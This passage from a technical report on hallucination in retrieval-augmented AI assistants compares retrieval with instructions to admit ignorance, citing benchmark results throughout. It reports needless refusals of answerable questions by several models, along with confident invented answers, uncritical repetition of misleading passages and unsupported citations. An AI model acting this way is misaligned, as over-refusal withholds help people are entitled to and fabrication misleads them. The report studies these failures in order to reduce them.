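Recall matters because retrieval closes a gap in the model's knowledge only if it finds the answer. If r is the recall on questions whose answers the model hasn't learned, then

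new gap share = u × (1 − r)

The charity's closed-book assistant had a gap share of 0.4. With a recall of 55.7%, the gap share would fall to 0.18, and with 82.0% it would fall to 0.07. If g stayed at 0.6 and e at 0.05, the share of wrong answers would drop from 27% to about 15% with the lower recall and about 9% with the higher. Even with perfect recall, 5% of answers would be wrong, because the assistant would still make mistakes when it had the answer.

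Retrieving more pages raises recall, but it also adds irrelevant text. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of pages from 50 to 100 on Natural Questions, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 55.9% to 57.2%. With 200 pages, accuracy fell to 56.9%, although recall had risen by another five points. Giving the model the pages in smaller batches, starting with the highest-ranked, was slightly more accurate (57.8%) and used only 77 pages on average.

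Accuracy can exceed recall. On TriviaQA, the model answered 83.9% of the questions correctly with 100 pages, though the right page was among them for only 72.2%. It must have answered some questions from memory or from pages that the benchmark didn't list as correct. The charity can't count on this for its own rules, which the model never learned and which may appear in only one passage.

### The same models with and without search

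To isolate the effect of retrieval, a test should use the same model and the same questions, with and without search. The closed-book and search parts of the FACTS benchmark don't do this.

Search can remove most wrong answers to short factual questions. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly without web access. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was 95.1% accurate with web search, so at most 4.9% of its answers were wrong, a reduction of nearly nine-tenths. The two figures come from different sources, so other settings may have differed. SimpleQA's answers have also been public since 2024, and a search might occasionally find the answer key. Search still probably accounts for most of the difference, given its size.

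OpenAI also tested longer answers with browsing off and on, using prompts that asked for biographies of notable people or detailed explanations of objects and concepts. One copy of o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, and another checked them on the web in batches of ten. Two OpenAI charts show the results, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

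| Model and type of prompt | False claims, browsing off | False claims, browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| o3, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% |

Browsing reduced false claims by about three-quarters in biographies but by only about a quarter to a third in answers about concepts, probably because biographies contain more facts that rarely appear in training text. Even without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors in biographies than o3 did with browsing.

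The gain was smaller when models could search only Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 594 answerable questions, using an embedding model to find passages and allowing up to ten searches per question. Search raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8%, so the share of questions answered wrongly or not at all fell by about 30%. Small models benefited most. Llama-3.2-3B, with 3 billion parameters, went from 43% to 64%, slightly above the 62.5% that o4-mini achieved without search.

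Wrong answers to questions that combine several facts can be harder to fix with retrieval. For one part of the FACTS search set, Cheng and colleagues took questions about obscure subjects and replaced the main name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon. Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of these questions correctly without search and 38% with it. Later models do much better on the full search set, but the published accuracy and abstention rates imply that the 15 models tested in 2025 still answered about 8–32% of the questions incorrectly.

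#### Answers that must cite their sources

Fan and colleagues set a harder test, with questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. An automated judge checked this by retrieving the full text of sources, including PDFs. For programming, the judge looked for invented software packages and functions, and counted the whole response as hallucinated if it found even one.

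| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

On average, search reduced the hallucination rate by 29% for GPT-5.2 and by half for Claude. The rate rose for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

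Search was much better at preventing invented sources than unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6%, while the share not supported by the cited source fell only from 74% to 52%. For Claude, the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 30%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they often couldn't check a paper's details. GPT-5.2 tended to cite research papers and Claude encyclopedic sources, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

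Without search, a model has to cite sources from memory, which is difficult, and a true claim with the wrong reference counts as a hallucination. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from better references rather than fewer false claims.

The same model can have a much lower hallucination rate on ordinary questions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. Its test prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, whereas Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and required a supporting source for each claim. Neither figure is a good estimate for the charity, whose questions are simple but may be answered in only one document.

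The hallucination tests in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card use conversations in which users had reported factual errors. They don't compare the model with and without search, so they don't show how much search helps.

### Questions that retrieval can't answer

Retrieval can't supply a fact that isn't in the collection, however good the search is. If a member asks whether a ladder is available this afternoon, the handbook won't help, and the assistant would need access to the charity's lending records. If staff know a rule but have never written it down, the assistant can't retrieve it until someone adds it to the collection.

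Some questions have no answer to find. Xie and colleagues tested three kinds:

- Unknown answers, such as who won the 2030 World Cup.
- False premises, such as how many eggs tigers lay.
- Missing details, such as what the capital of Georgia is, which could mean the country or the US state.

Search didn't make the models better at abstaining on such questions. One small model, Hermes3-3B, abstained on 61% of these questions without search and only 28% with it. On average, the other eight models abstained on about 63% of questions with unknown answers, with or without search. For each of the other two kinds, their average abstention rate fell by about four points with search, to only 23% for questions with missing details.

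Documents can still help with a false premise if they contradict it. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more often when the retrieved text indicated that a question had no answer. If members keep asking why the charity stopped lending chainsaws, staff could add a line to the handbook saying that it has never lent them.

Other questions require judgement. If a member asks whether a ladder is safe to use on a sloping lawn, retrieval can provide the manufacturer's limits, but someone also has to inspect the lawn to judge whether it falls within them.

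## Why systems with retrieved documents still invent answers

An assistant with retrieval, such as the charity's, can give wrong answers because of the search, the documents, or the way the model uses the documents.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The search misses the passage | A member asks what to pay up front for "some steps". The search misses the price list, and the assistant invents a £10 deposit. |
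| The passage is irrelevant | The search returns the £30 deposit for a ladder rack, and the assistant gives that as the deposit for a ladder. |
| The passage is outdated | The collection still contains the old price list, and the assistant answers £15. |
| The passage conflicts with what the model learned | The handbook says loans last five days. The assistant says a week, which is common elsewhere. |
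| The model misreads the passage | The handbook asks for identification for "most power tools". The assistant says it is needed for all of them. |
| The citation doesn't support the answer | The assistant states a late fee of £2 a day and links to the price list, which doesn't mention late fees. |

When the search misses the passage or returns an irrelevant one, the assistant still lacks the answer. The question stays in the gap, and g determines how often the assistant invents an answer. When the assistant misreads a passage that contains the answer, the mistake adds to e. A wrong citation may neither leave the question in the gap nor add to e, because the answer may still be true, but it makes the answer harder to check.

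### Deciding whether the documents are sufficient

A passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient.

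The answer may require combining several facts, but the text has to supply the links between them. A reader can infer that Bob was born in New York if the text states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there, but not if it states only that his mother was born there.

This definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so software can apply it while a user waits. It also means that sufficient context can be false. For example, the charity's old price list is sufficient for a question about the ladder deposit because it gives a plausible answer.

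Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether a context was sufficient to answer a question. Given instructions and one example, the model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 pairs of questions and contexts. Checking only whether the known right answer appeared in the text matched the labels on 81%. The researchers then used the model to judge the contexts in three standard question sets. In one of them, Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, about 55% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the set includes the passages.

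### What models do when the answer is missing

In a study by Joren and colleagues, models abstained less when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered some of the questions. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. The researchers suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

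The models also gave right answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Many of these answers probably came from training. In other cases, the models inferred a fact missing from the context. For example, one question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, this is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, so the model only had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

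Abstaining whenever the retrieved documents lack enough information would discard many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict hallucinations from the language model's own confidence and a label for whether the documents were sufficient. The software withholds an answer if the combined score is below a threshold, which the developer can adjust. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The gain varied between question sets, and Gemma showed no gain on Musique.

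The study also found wrong answers that better search would not fix, because the context was sufficient but the model failed, for instance, to combine the facts or do the necessary arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model would say that an answer was absent. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of Wikipedia pages that did not include the page with the answer. Although the prompt instructed the model to admit ignorance, it gave a false answer in 54.3% of cases. Adding two, four, six or eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them showing the model declining to answer, did not significantly improve the results.

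This tendency also made page order important. When the software supplied the highest-ranked batches first, the model received fewer than 0.5 irrelevant batches on average before reaching the right page. In reverse order, it had to reject 3.8, and its accuracy was considerably lower.

The 54.3% figure may be somewhat too high, because some Wikipedia pages contain an answer that the benchmark doesn't list. Gemini 1.5 Pro also dates from 2024, and Wang and colleagues note that later Gemini models are better.

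### Tests on newer models

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, including some released in 2026, on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The systems could search only wiki pages from before April 2025. Three hundred of the questions were about later additions to the game, so the answers were not in the documents or, as far as the researchers could tell, in the models' training data.

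One of these questions asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention, because an item missing from old documents may still exist.

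The table gives the share of the 300 questions on which a model admitted ignorance. With repeated search, the model could run up to two more rounds if it rated the first results insufficient.

| Model | No search | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 0.5% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
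| Average of all models and settings | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

A single search more than tripled correct abstention on average. This seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, but they counted abstentions on all questions, including those the documents answered. Even without documents, their models also declined many more questions, which left less room for improvement. It may also be easier to tell that something is missing from a list of every other kind of horse armour than from no text at all.

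After one search, the models still failed to admit ignorance on more than 40% of the unanswerable questions. About 14% of the responses denied the question's premise, and about 30% gave an answer. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining.

Repeated search reduced correct abstention in 30 of the 40 combinations of model and setting. For example, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching again, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered correct abstention, so the extra text may matter more than the extra searches. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%, because the first search had already found the right passage for 91% of them. On a small collection like the charity's, repeated searching could therefore add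 more invented answers than correct ones.

Documents may also cover only some parts of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with three-part questions on subjects such as UK immigration. One set of reference material said that migrants must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder. It did not say what the surcharge pays for, but a model might easily conclude that healthcare is then free for the whole family.

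When the prompt supplied the material without explaining how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the question parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover part of the question. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, or to 2% and 9% when a stronger model graded the same answers.

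This result is much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but the tests differ in more than the model. Mohammadi supplied short texts, while Wang and colleagues supplied large batches of Wikipedia pages that a search had ranked as relevant. Mohammadi's test was also small, with five scenarios in 30 variations, all by one author. Still, it suggests that an admission instruction can work very well when the material is short and clear, like the charity's price list.

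### Refusing questions the model could answer

Irrelevant documents can also make a model decline a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the example of a question about when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. A model that knows the date may reply "I don't know" if the only passage it receives is about the first monobob event on 14 February.

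Researchers tested Qwen models on Chinese questions and Llama models on English ones. Without documents, Qwen-2.5-7B declined none of the questions they judged it should be able to answer. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 35.5% of them. When one of the ten passages was relevant, it declined none.

Zhou and colleagues also measured calibration on the questions that the models did answer, using agreement among 16 sampled answers to measure confidence. The Brier score for the Llama model was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.026 when one passage was relevant (lower is better). Compared with using no documents, the model's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right when one passage was relevant, and a worse guide when none was.

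Both models are small and date from 2024, but larger models can also refuse needlessly. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had a 12% rate of over-abstention, or declining to answer despite having enough information. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B also tended to abstain too often.

### Training models to abstain with documents

R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that this increased needless refusals, from 35.5% to 67.8% for Qwen when it was given ten irrelevant passages. Including irrelevant passages in the training examples worked better. The model learned to answer from memory when it could and otherwise to decline, and its needless refusals fell to 27.0%. However, when one of the passages was relevant, the combined share of correct answers and proper refusals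 fell from 86.3% before training to 78.7%.

Their best results came from adding a check to the trained model. The check compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to determine whether to rely on the model's memory, and the model abstains only if neither source seems good enough. In the test with only irrelevant passages, this reduced needless refusals to 17.6% and raised the share of correct answers and proper refusals from 62.0% to 72.9%.

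Reinforcement learning is another option. TruthRL's fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 treat a confident error the same as a hesitant one. They also treat all abstentions alike, whether or not the model usually gets the question right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, adjust the rewards for both. If c is the average probability of the tokens in the answer, the rewards are

right answer: 1 − 0.5(1 − c)²

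wrong answer: −1 − 0.5c²

A wrong answer with a c of 0.9 earns −1.41, while one with a c of 0.3 earns −1.05.

For abstentions, the reward depends on how well the model does when it answers the same question. Training samples several responses to each question and estimates q, the probability that the model's answers to it are right less than half the time. An abstention earns

0.5(2q − 1)

If four of the model's five attempted answers are wrong, q is 0.89 and an abstention scores +0.39. If four are right, q is 0.11 and an abstention scores −0.39.

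The researchers tested two models on three question sets, with five Wikipedia passages for each question. The averages below are calculated from their published scores. In the first row for each model, the researchers prompted the untrained model to answer only if confident.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction only | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 42% | 20% | 37% |
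| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction only | 39% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 38% | 23% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CalibraRL | 40% | 19% | 41% |

For Qwen, CalibraRL gave slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than TruthRL. For Llama, it gave about 6 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also about 6 fewer right ones, so it was an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

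CalibraRL also reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 30.8%. The gap was still about 24 percentage points, down from 35.

Other training methods have similar drawbacks. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain when documents are insufficient. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

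### Passages that contain the wrong answer

An instruction to admit ignorance usually doesn't cover documents that contain a false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared how three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, handled missing and misleading evidence. For the misleading version of each question, software replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one. In a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, it replaced Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. The other four passages contained no answer.

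With an explicit instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing. When one passage was misleading, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false name or figure and only 3% were correct. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering made little difference.

It is debatable whether this should count as a failure of the models, because the prompt told them to use only the supplied text, and the false name came from that text. But the user still gets a wrong answer, with no indication that the source was unreliable.

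One check is to ask the model the same question without documents and abstain if it confidently gives a different answer. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. Documents are most useful when the model's memory is wrong or out of date, which is when this check tends to reject them. Setiawan also tried a separate model that checked whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. This kept more of the correct answers, but failed when the memory and the passage contained the same error.

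Neither check would help with the charity's old price list. The model never learned the ladder deposit, so it has no reliable memory to compare with the £15 in the document. The charity has to remove the old list or put dates on its documents.

When a document and the model's memory disagree, the model may follow either. Setiawan cites early research in which models tended to keep to their memory, and later research in which they readily accepted contrary evidence if it was coherent and convincing. An assistant that says loans last a week would be wrongly following its memory, and one that names Anne Archer would be wrongly following a document.

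### Misreadings and unsupported citations

Even when a model stays within its documents, it may overstate them. In Mohammadi's tests with the added instruction, most of the remaining errors were overstatements. The material said that many job sites prohibit bots, but a model asked whether it could use one simply answered "No". Similarly, a model turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a required English test score of 6.5.

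These errors are hard to count because graders disagree. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded its own answers on the covered parts, it found an unsupported addition or overstatement in only 2% of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 17% of the same answers. Mohammadi also disagreed with both graders on many borderline cases, but was mistaken in some of them.

Commercial tools have similar problems. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools that search databases of cases and statutes. They used about 200 questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its source didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%.

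One answer from Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, a test the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Legal databases contain many decisions that no longer apply, so a search can easily find a relevant but outdated passage. The tools have changed since 2024, so these rates may no longer hold.

Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis that found one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and found that all were bad at citing news articles.

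A higher figure comes from Haus Research's audit of Perplexity, an AI search engine. According to *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, the auditors checked 1,826 citations for claims about 210 technology companies. They found that 34.7% of the cited pages either wouldn't open or contained none of the figures in the claim. This figure measures failed citations rather than false claims, since a claim can be true even if its link is broken. Still, a user who tried to check the answers would often have failed.

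The same post describes a second audit, in which a network of 215,128 machine-made pages about the "best software" had become the third-largest source for Perplexity's product recommendations. An answer may be entirely faithful to such a page. A system that searches the web therefore depends on the quality of pages its operator doesn't control, whereas the charity can at least choose its own documents.

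### Checking and repairing the answer

Software can compare each claim in a finished answer with the documents before a user sees it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions in which people have marked the unsupported passages. Their system works in four steps:

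1. A trained detector flags responses that seem to contain unsupported content.
2. Software splits each flagged response into individual claims.
3. A language model estimates the probability that the source supports each claim.
4. If the probability is below 50%, the software repairs the claim.

The researchers compared three ways to repair an unsupported claim: deleting it, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. In one case, the claim included a fact from the source, that a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison, and a detail that was not in the source, that she was arrested on 26 March. Deleting the claim removed both the date and the prison term. The other two repairs removed the date and kept the prison term.

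The detector flagged 916 of 2,700 responses. Language models then judged whether each flagged response still contained unsupported content after repair.

| Repair | Claims kept | Judged faulty by Qwen | Judged faulty by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Deletion | 62% | 54% | 65% |
| Replacement with source text | 72% | 62% | 69% |
| Rewriting | 79% | 65% | 71% |

Deletion removed the most errors but also the most content. The choice between the methods depends on how useful the remaining text is, which Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure. In one case, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence from the source about the menu. The new sentence was supported but unrelated to the original claim.

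The judges were also unreliable. The third, Gemma, still flagged at least 94% of the responses as faulty after every kind of repair. Before any repair, the three judges flagged 74–98% of the responses that human annotators had marked as clean. All three ranked the repairs in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

The support check caught 86% of the claims that people had marked as unsupported, but people had not marked 60% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean responses that reached the repair stage. It also couldn't repair the 203 faulty responses that the detector had missed, more than a fifth of all the faulty ones. The method reduces unsupported content but also removes a considerable amount of sound content, at least with this detector and threshold. With a stricter definition of what to flag, the system would remove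 fewer sound claims but miss more unsupported ones.

A support check can also penalise a model for admitting ignorance. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, a common tool that measures what share of an answer's statements the documents support. RAGAS treated "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the documents contained no such statement. It gave less than full marks to all 20 responses in the trial, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. A developer using such a score to filter answers would need to exempt abstentions.

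For the charity, a support check would be most useful for catching invented late fees and citations to the wrong page. But it would pass the £15 deposit, because the old price list supports that amount.

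## The two methods compared and combined

A fair comparison would put the same questions to the same model under four conditions: with neither method, with only an instruction to admit ignorance, with only retrieved documents, and with both. All four are needed because the effect of one method may depend on the other. For example, an instruction that works without documents could fail once the prompt also contains passages on roughly the right subject. Most studies leave out at least one condition.

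### A small test of all four conditions

*Honest AI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry to a competition that Meta ran on the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark (CRAG). CRAG has 4,409 questions in five subject areas, with simulated searches of the web and of a database of linked facts. A perfect answer scores 1, an acceptable one 0.5, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1.

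Before building their entry, the team tried all four conditions on Llama 3 8B, with 100 questions in each test.

| Condition | Films: right | Films: wrong | Films: declined | Finance: right | Finance: wrong | Finance: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 46% | 0% | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Instruction only | 26% | 41% | 33% | 10% | 41% | 49% |
| Retrieval only | 52% | 48% | 0% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
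| Both | 35% | 55% | 10% | 19% | 55% | 26% |

Retrieval alone changed almost nothing. The instruction alone gave the fewest wrong answers in both subjects, but on films it led to 28 fewer right answers and only 5 fewer wrong ones. Using both produced more wrong answers than the instruction alone, because the model declined less often when it had documents.

These results are weak evidence about current systems. The model was small and the search was basic. With 100 questions per test, differences of less than ten points could easily be due to chance, and the tests may not all have used the same questions. Besides telling the model to admit ignorance, the instruction included other things, such as rules about the format of the answer.

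For the competition, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on examples in which "i don't know" replaced the answers to most kinds of question. Adding retrieval for film questions raised the model's score from 0.073 to 0.086 in the team's own tests. A system that declined every question would have scored 0, so in 2024 even this combination did little better on CRAG than not answering at all.

### Instruction, retrieval and training on one model

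Huang and colleagues at Meta tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, in three of the four conditions. They instructed the model to answer only if confident and otherwise to reply "I am unsure about the answer". They also trained a version called ConfQA by asking the original model 3,000 simple factual questions, then fine-tuning it to give the true answer where it had been right and to say it was unsure where it had been wrong.

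The full system, ConfRAG, starts ConfQA and a search at the same time. If ConfQA answers, the software stops the search and shows that answer. If ConfQA is unsure, the software waits for the documents, and the original Llama answers from them. The CRAG results below cover 642 questions whose answers don't change over time.

| Condition | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong |
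|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.0% | 35.9% | 58.7% | 25.7% |
| Instruction only | 16.8% | 35.2% | 57.5% | 20.2% |
| Retrieval only | 78.1% | 10.5% | 61.1% | 23.8% |
| ConfQA with the instruction, no documents | 4.9% | 2.1% | 39.4% | 4.4% |
| ConfRAG | 77.2% | 11.5% | 62.3% | 23.5% |

The better method depended on the questions. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts that a web search can usually find, retrieval removed about 70% of the wrong answers and the instruction removed almost none. On CRAG, where many questions require reasoning over several search results, the instruction removed more wrong answers than retrieval did, but by less than four points.

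Training greatly strengthened the instruction's effect. On CRAG, the instruction cut the original model's wrong answers by 5.5 percentage points. It cut those of the trained model, ConfQA, from 23.4% of the questions to 4.4%, but also lowered its right answers by nearly 18 points.

The last two rows also indicate how retrieval handled the questions ConfQA was unsure about. On CRAG, these made up 56.2% of all questions. After retrieval, they split into right answers (22.9% of all questions), wrong answers (19.1%) and abstentions (14.2%). Not searching would have been better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. Retrieval did far better on SimpleQA, where it added 72.3 percentage points of right answers and 9.4 of wrong ones.

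Huang and colleagues estimate that ConfRAG could exceed 95% accuracy if retrieval were perfect. They report no run in which the original model had both the documents and the instruction, the condition most likely to have reduced those 19.1 points.

### Adding documents to an instruction

Two studies from 2026 tested models that were instructed to admit ignorance, both with and without documents. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified three times. With permission to decline but no documents, it got 29% right and 55% wrong. With a similar instruction and OpenAI's file search, it got 95% right and about 2% wrong.

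This is close to the best that retrieval can do, because the researchers built the collection by finding one web document for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer. They disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai. The company's product was also tested, though without the instruction to decline, and it did not come first.

The 18 questions whose documents lacked the answer are a small test of the instruction, which was worded the same for OpenAI's system and Google's. Each system attempted the questions three times, for 54 attempts. OpenAI's system answered 12 times and was wrong 6 times, while Google's, running Gemini 3 Flash, answered 53 times and was wrong 20 times. Google's other 33 answers were right because the model already knew the facts, but it couldn't already know a charity's late fees.

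Documents also helped models decline the right questions in the Minecraft tests by Thakur and colleagues, where correct abstention more than tripled after one search. Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%, and models attempted 97.3% of them, up from 90.6%. In 33 of 40 combinations of model and setting, the model both declined more unanswerable questions and attempted more answerable ones. So the two methods can reinforce each other, contrary to the 2024 results on films and finance.

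### Adding an instruction to documents

Retrieval without an instruction to admit ignorance still leaves many errors. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash tested a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on 80 questions that take several steps, such as finding the capital of the country where someone was born. They tested it with neither method and with retrieval alone. For retrieval, the model looked up each person or place in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and could also fetch a Wikipedia article.

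The main automatic grader rated 77.5% of the answers factual with retrieval and 38.75% without. A stricter grader gave 60% and 32.5%. The researchers call the study exploratory because it is small. By the main grader, however, retrieval corrected 34 answers and made 3 wrong, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its size depends on the grader and is less certain. In a separate check, the retrieved material supported only 54 of 79 answers.

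Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested what an instruction adds when the prompt already has a place for source text. The 50 questions came in five groups of ten, which had a text with the answer, an incomplete text, no useful text, two conflicting texts, or a demand for a confident reply. Without an instruction, three older OpenAI models answered when they should have declined on 30–50% of all the questions. With one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never made this error, and GPT-3.5 Turbo made it on 6% of the questions. However, the instruction also led the two better models to needlessly refuse one of the ten answerable questions.

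When given conflicting texts, GPT-4o-mini always picked one of the two answers without the instruction and always declined with it. If the charity's search returned both the old and the new price list, an instruction might therefore stop the assistant from choosing £15. If the search returned only the old list, the instruction would probably not help because, according to Setiawan, such prompts make the model check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

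Results are less encouraging on harder tests. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) paired questions with texts that covered closely related subjects but lacked the answer. When told to reply "Not Provided" if the text lacked the answer, GPT-4 Turbo did so for 83.6% of these questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 51.8%.

#### Wording and search method

A developer who combines the methods has to decide whether the model may use its own knowledge as well as the retrieved documents. Thakur and colleagues tried both policies on a sample of their questions, giving the models one passage per question. Models told to use only the passage declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. When they could also use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable ones. The strict rule made models decline so many answerable questions partly because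 fewer than half of those questions came with the passage from which the researchers had written them.

The type of search also affects how often a system invents answers. A keyword search can come back empty, which shows that something is missing, whereas a search by meaning always returns the nearest passages. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this on 1,200 questions after removing the supporting passages. A system that searched with explicit word conditions invented answers to 8.3% of them, compared with 12.8% for one that combined keywords and meaning. Thakur and colleagues found a similar tendency across 12 models, which correctly abstained an average of 59.4% of the time with keyword search and 54.7% with combined search. But keyword search also lowered accuracy on answerable questions from about 70% to 66%.

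### A worked comparison

No large study covers all four conditions, but the share of wrong answers in each can be estimated as u·g + (1 − u)·e. The figures below are illustrative. Without either method, the system is assumed to lack the answer to 30% of questions (u) and to guess wrongly on 50% of those (g). The instruction lowers g to 20%. Retrieval lowers u to 8% but raises g to 60%, because passages that lack the answer can encourage guessing. The error rate on questions whose answer is available (e) stays at 2%.

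| Condition | u | g | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.5 | 16.4% | 68.6% | 15.0% |
| Instruction only | 0.30 | 0.2 | 7.4% | 68.6% | 24.0% |
| Retrieval only | 0.08 | 0.6 | 6.6% | 90.2% | 3.2% |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.2 | 3.4% | 90.2% | 6.4% |

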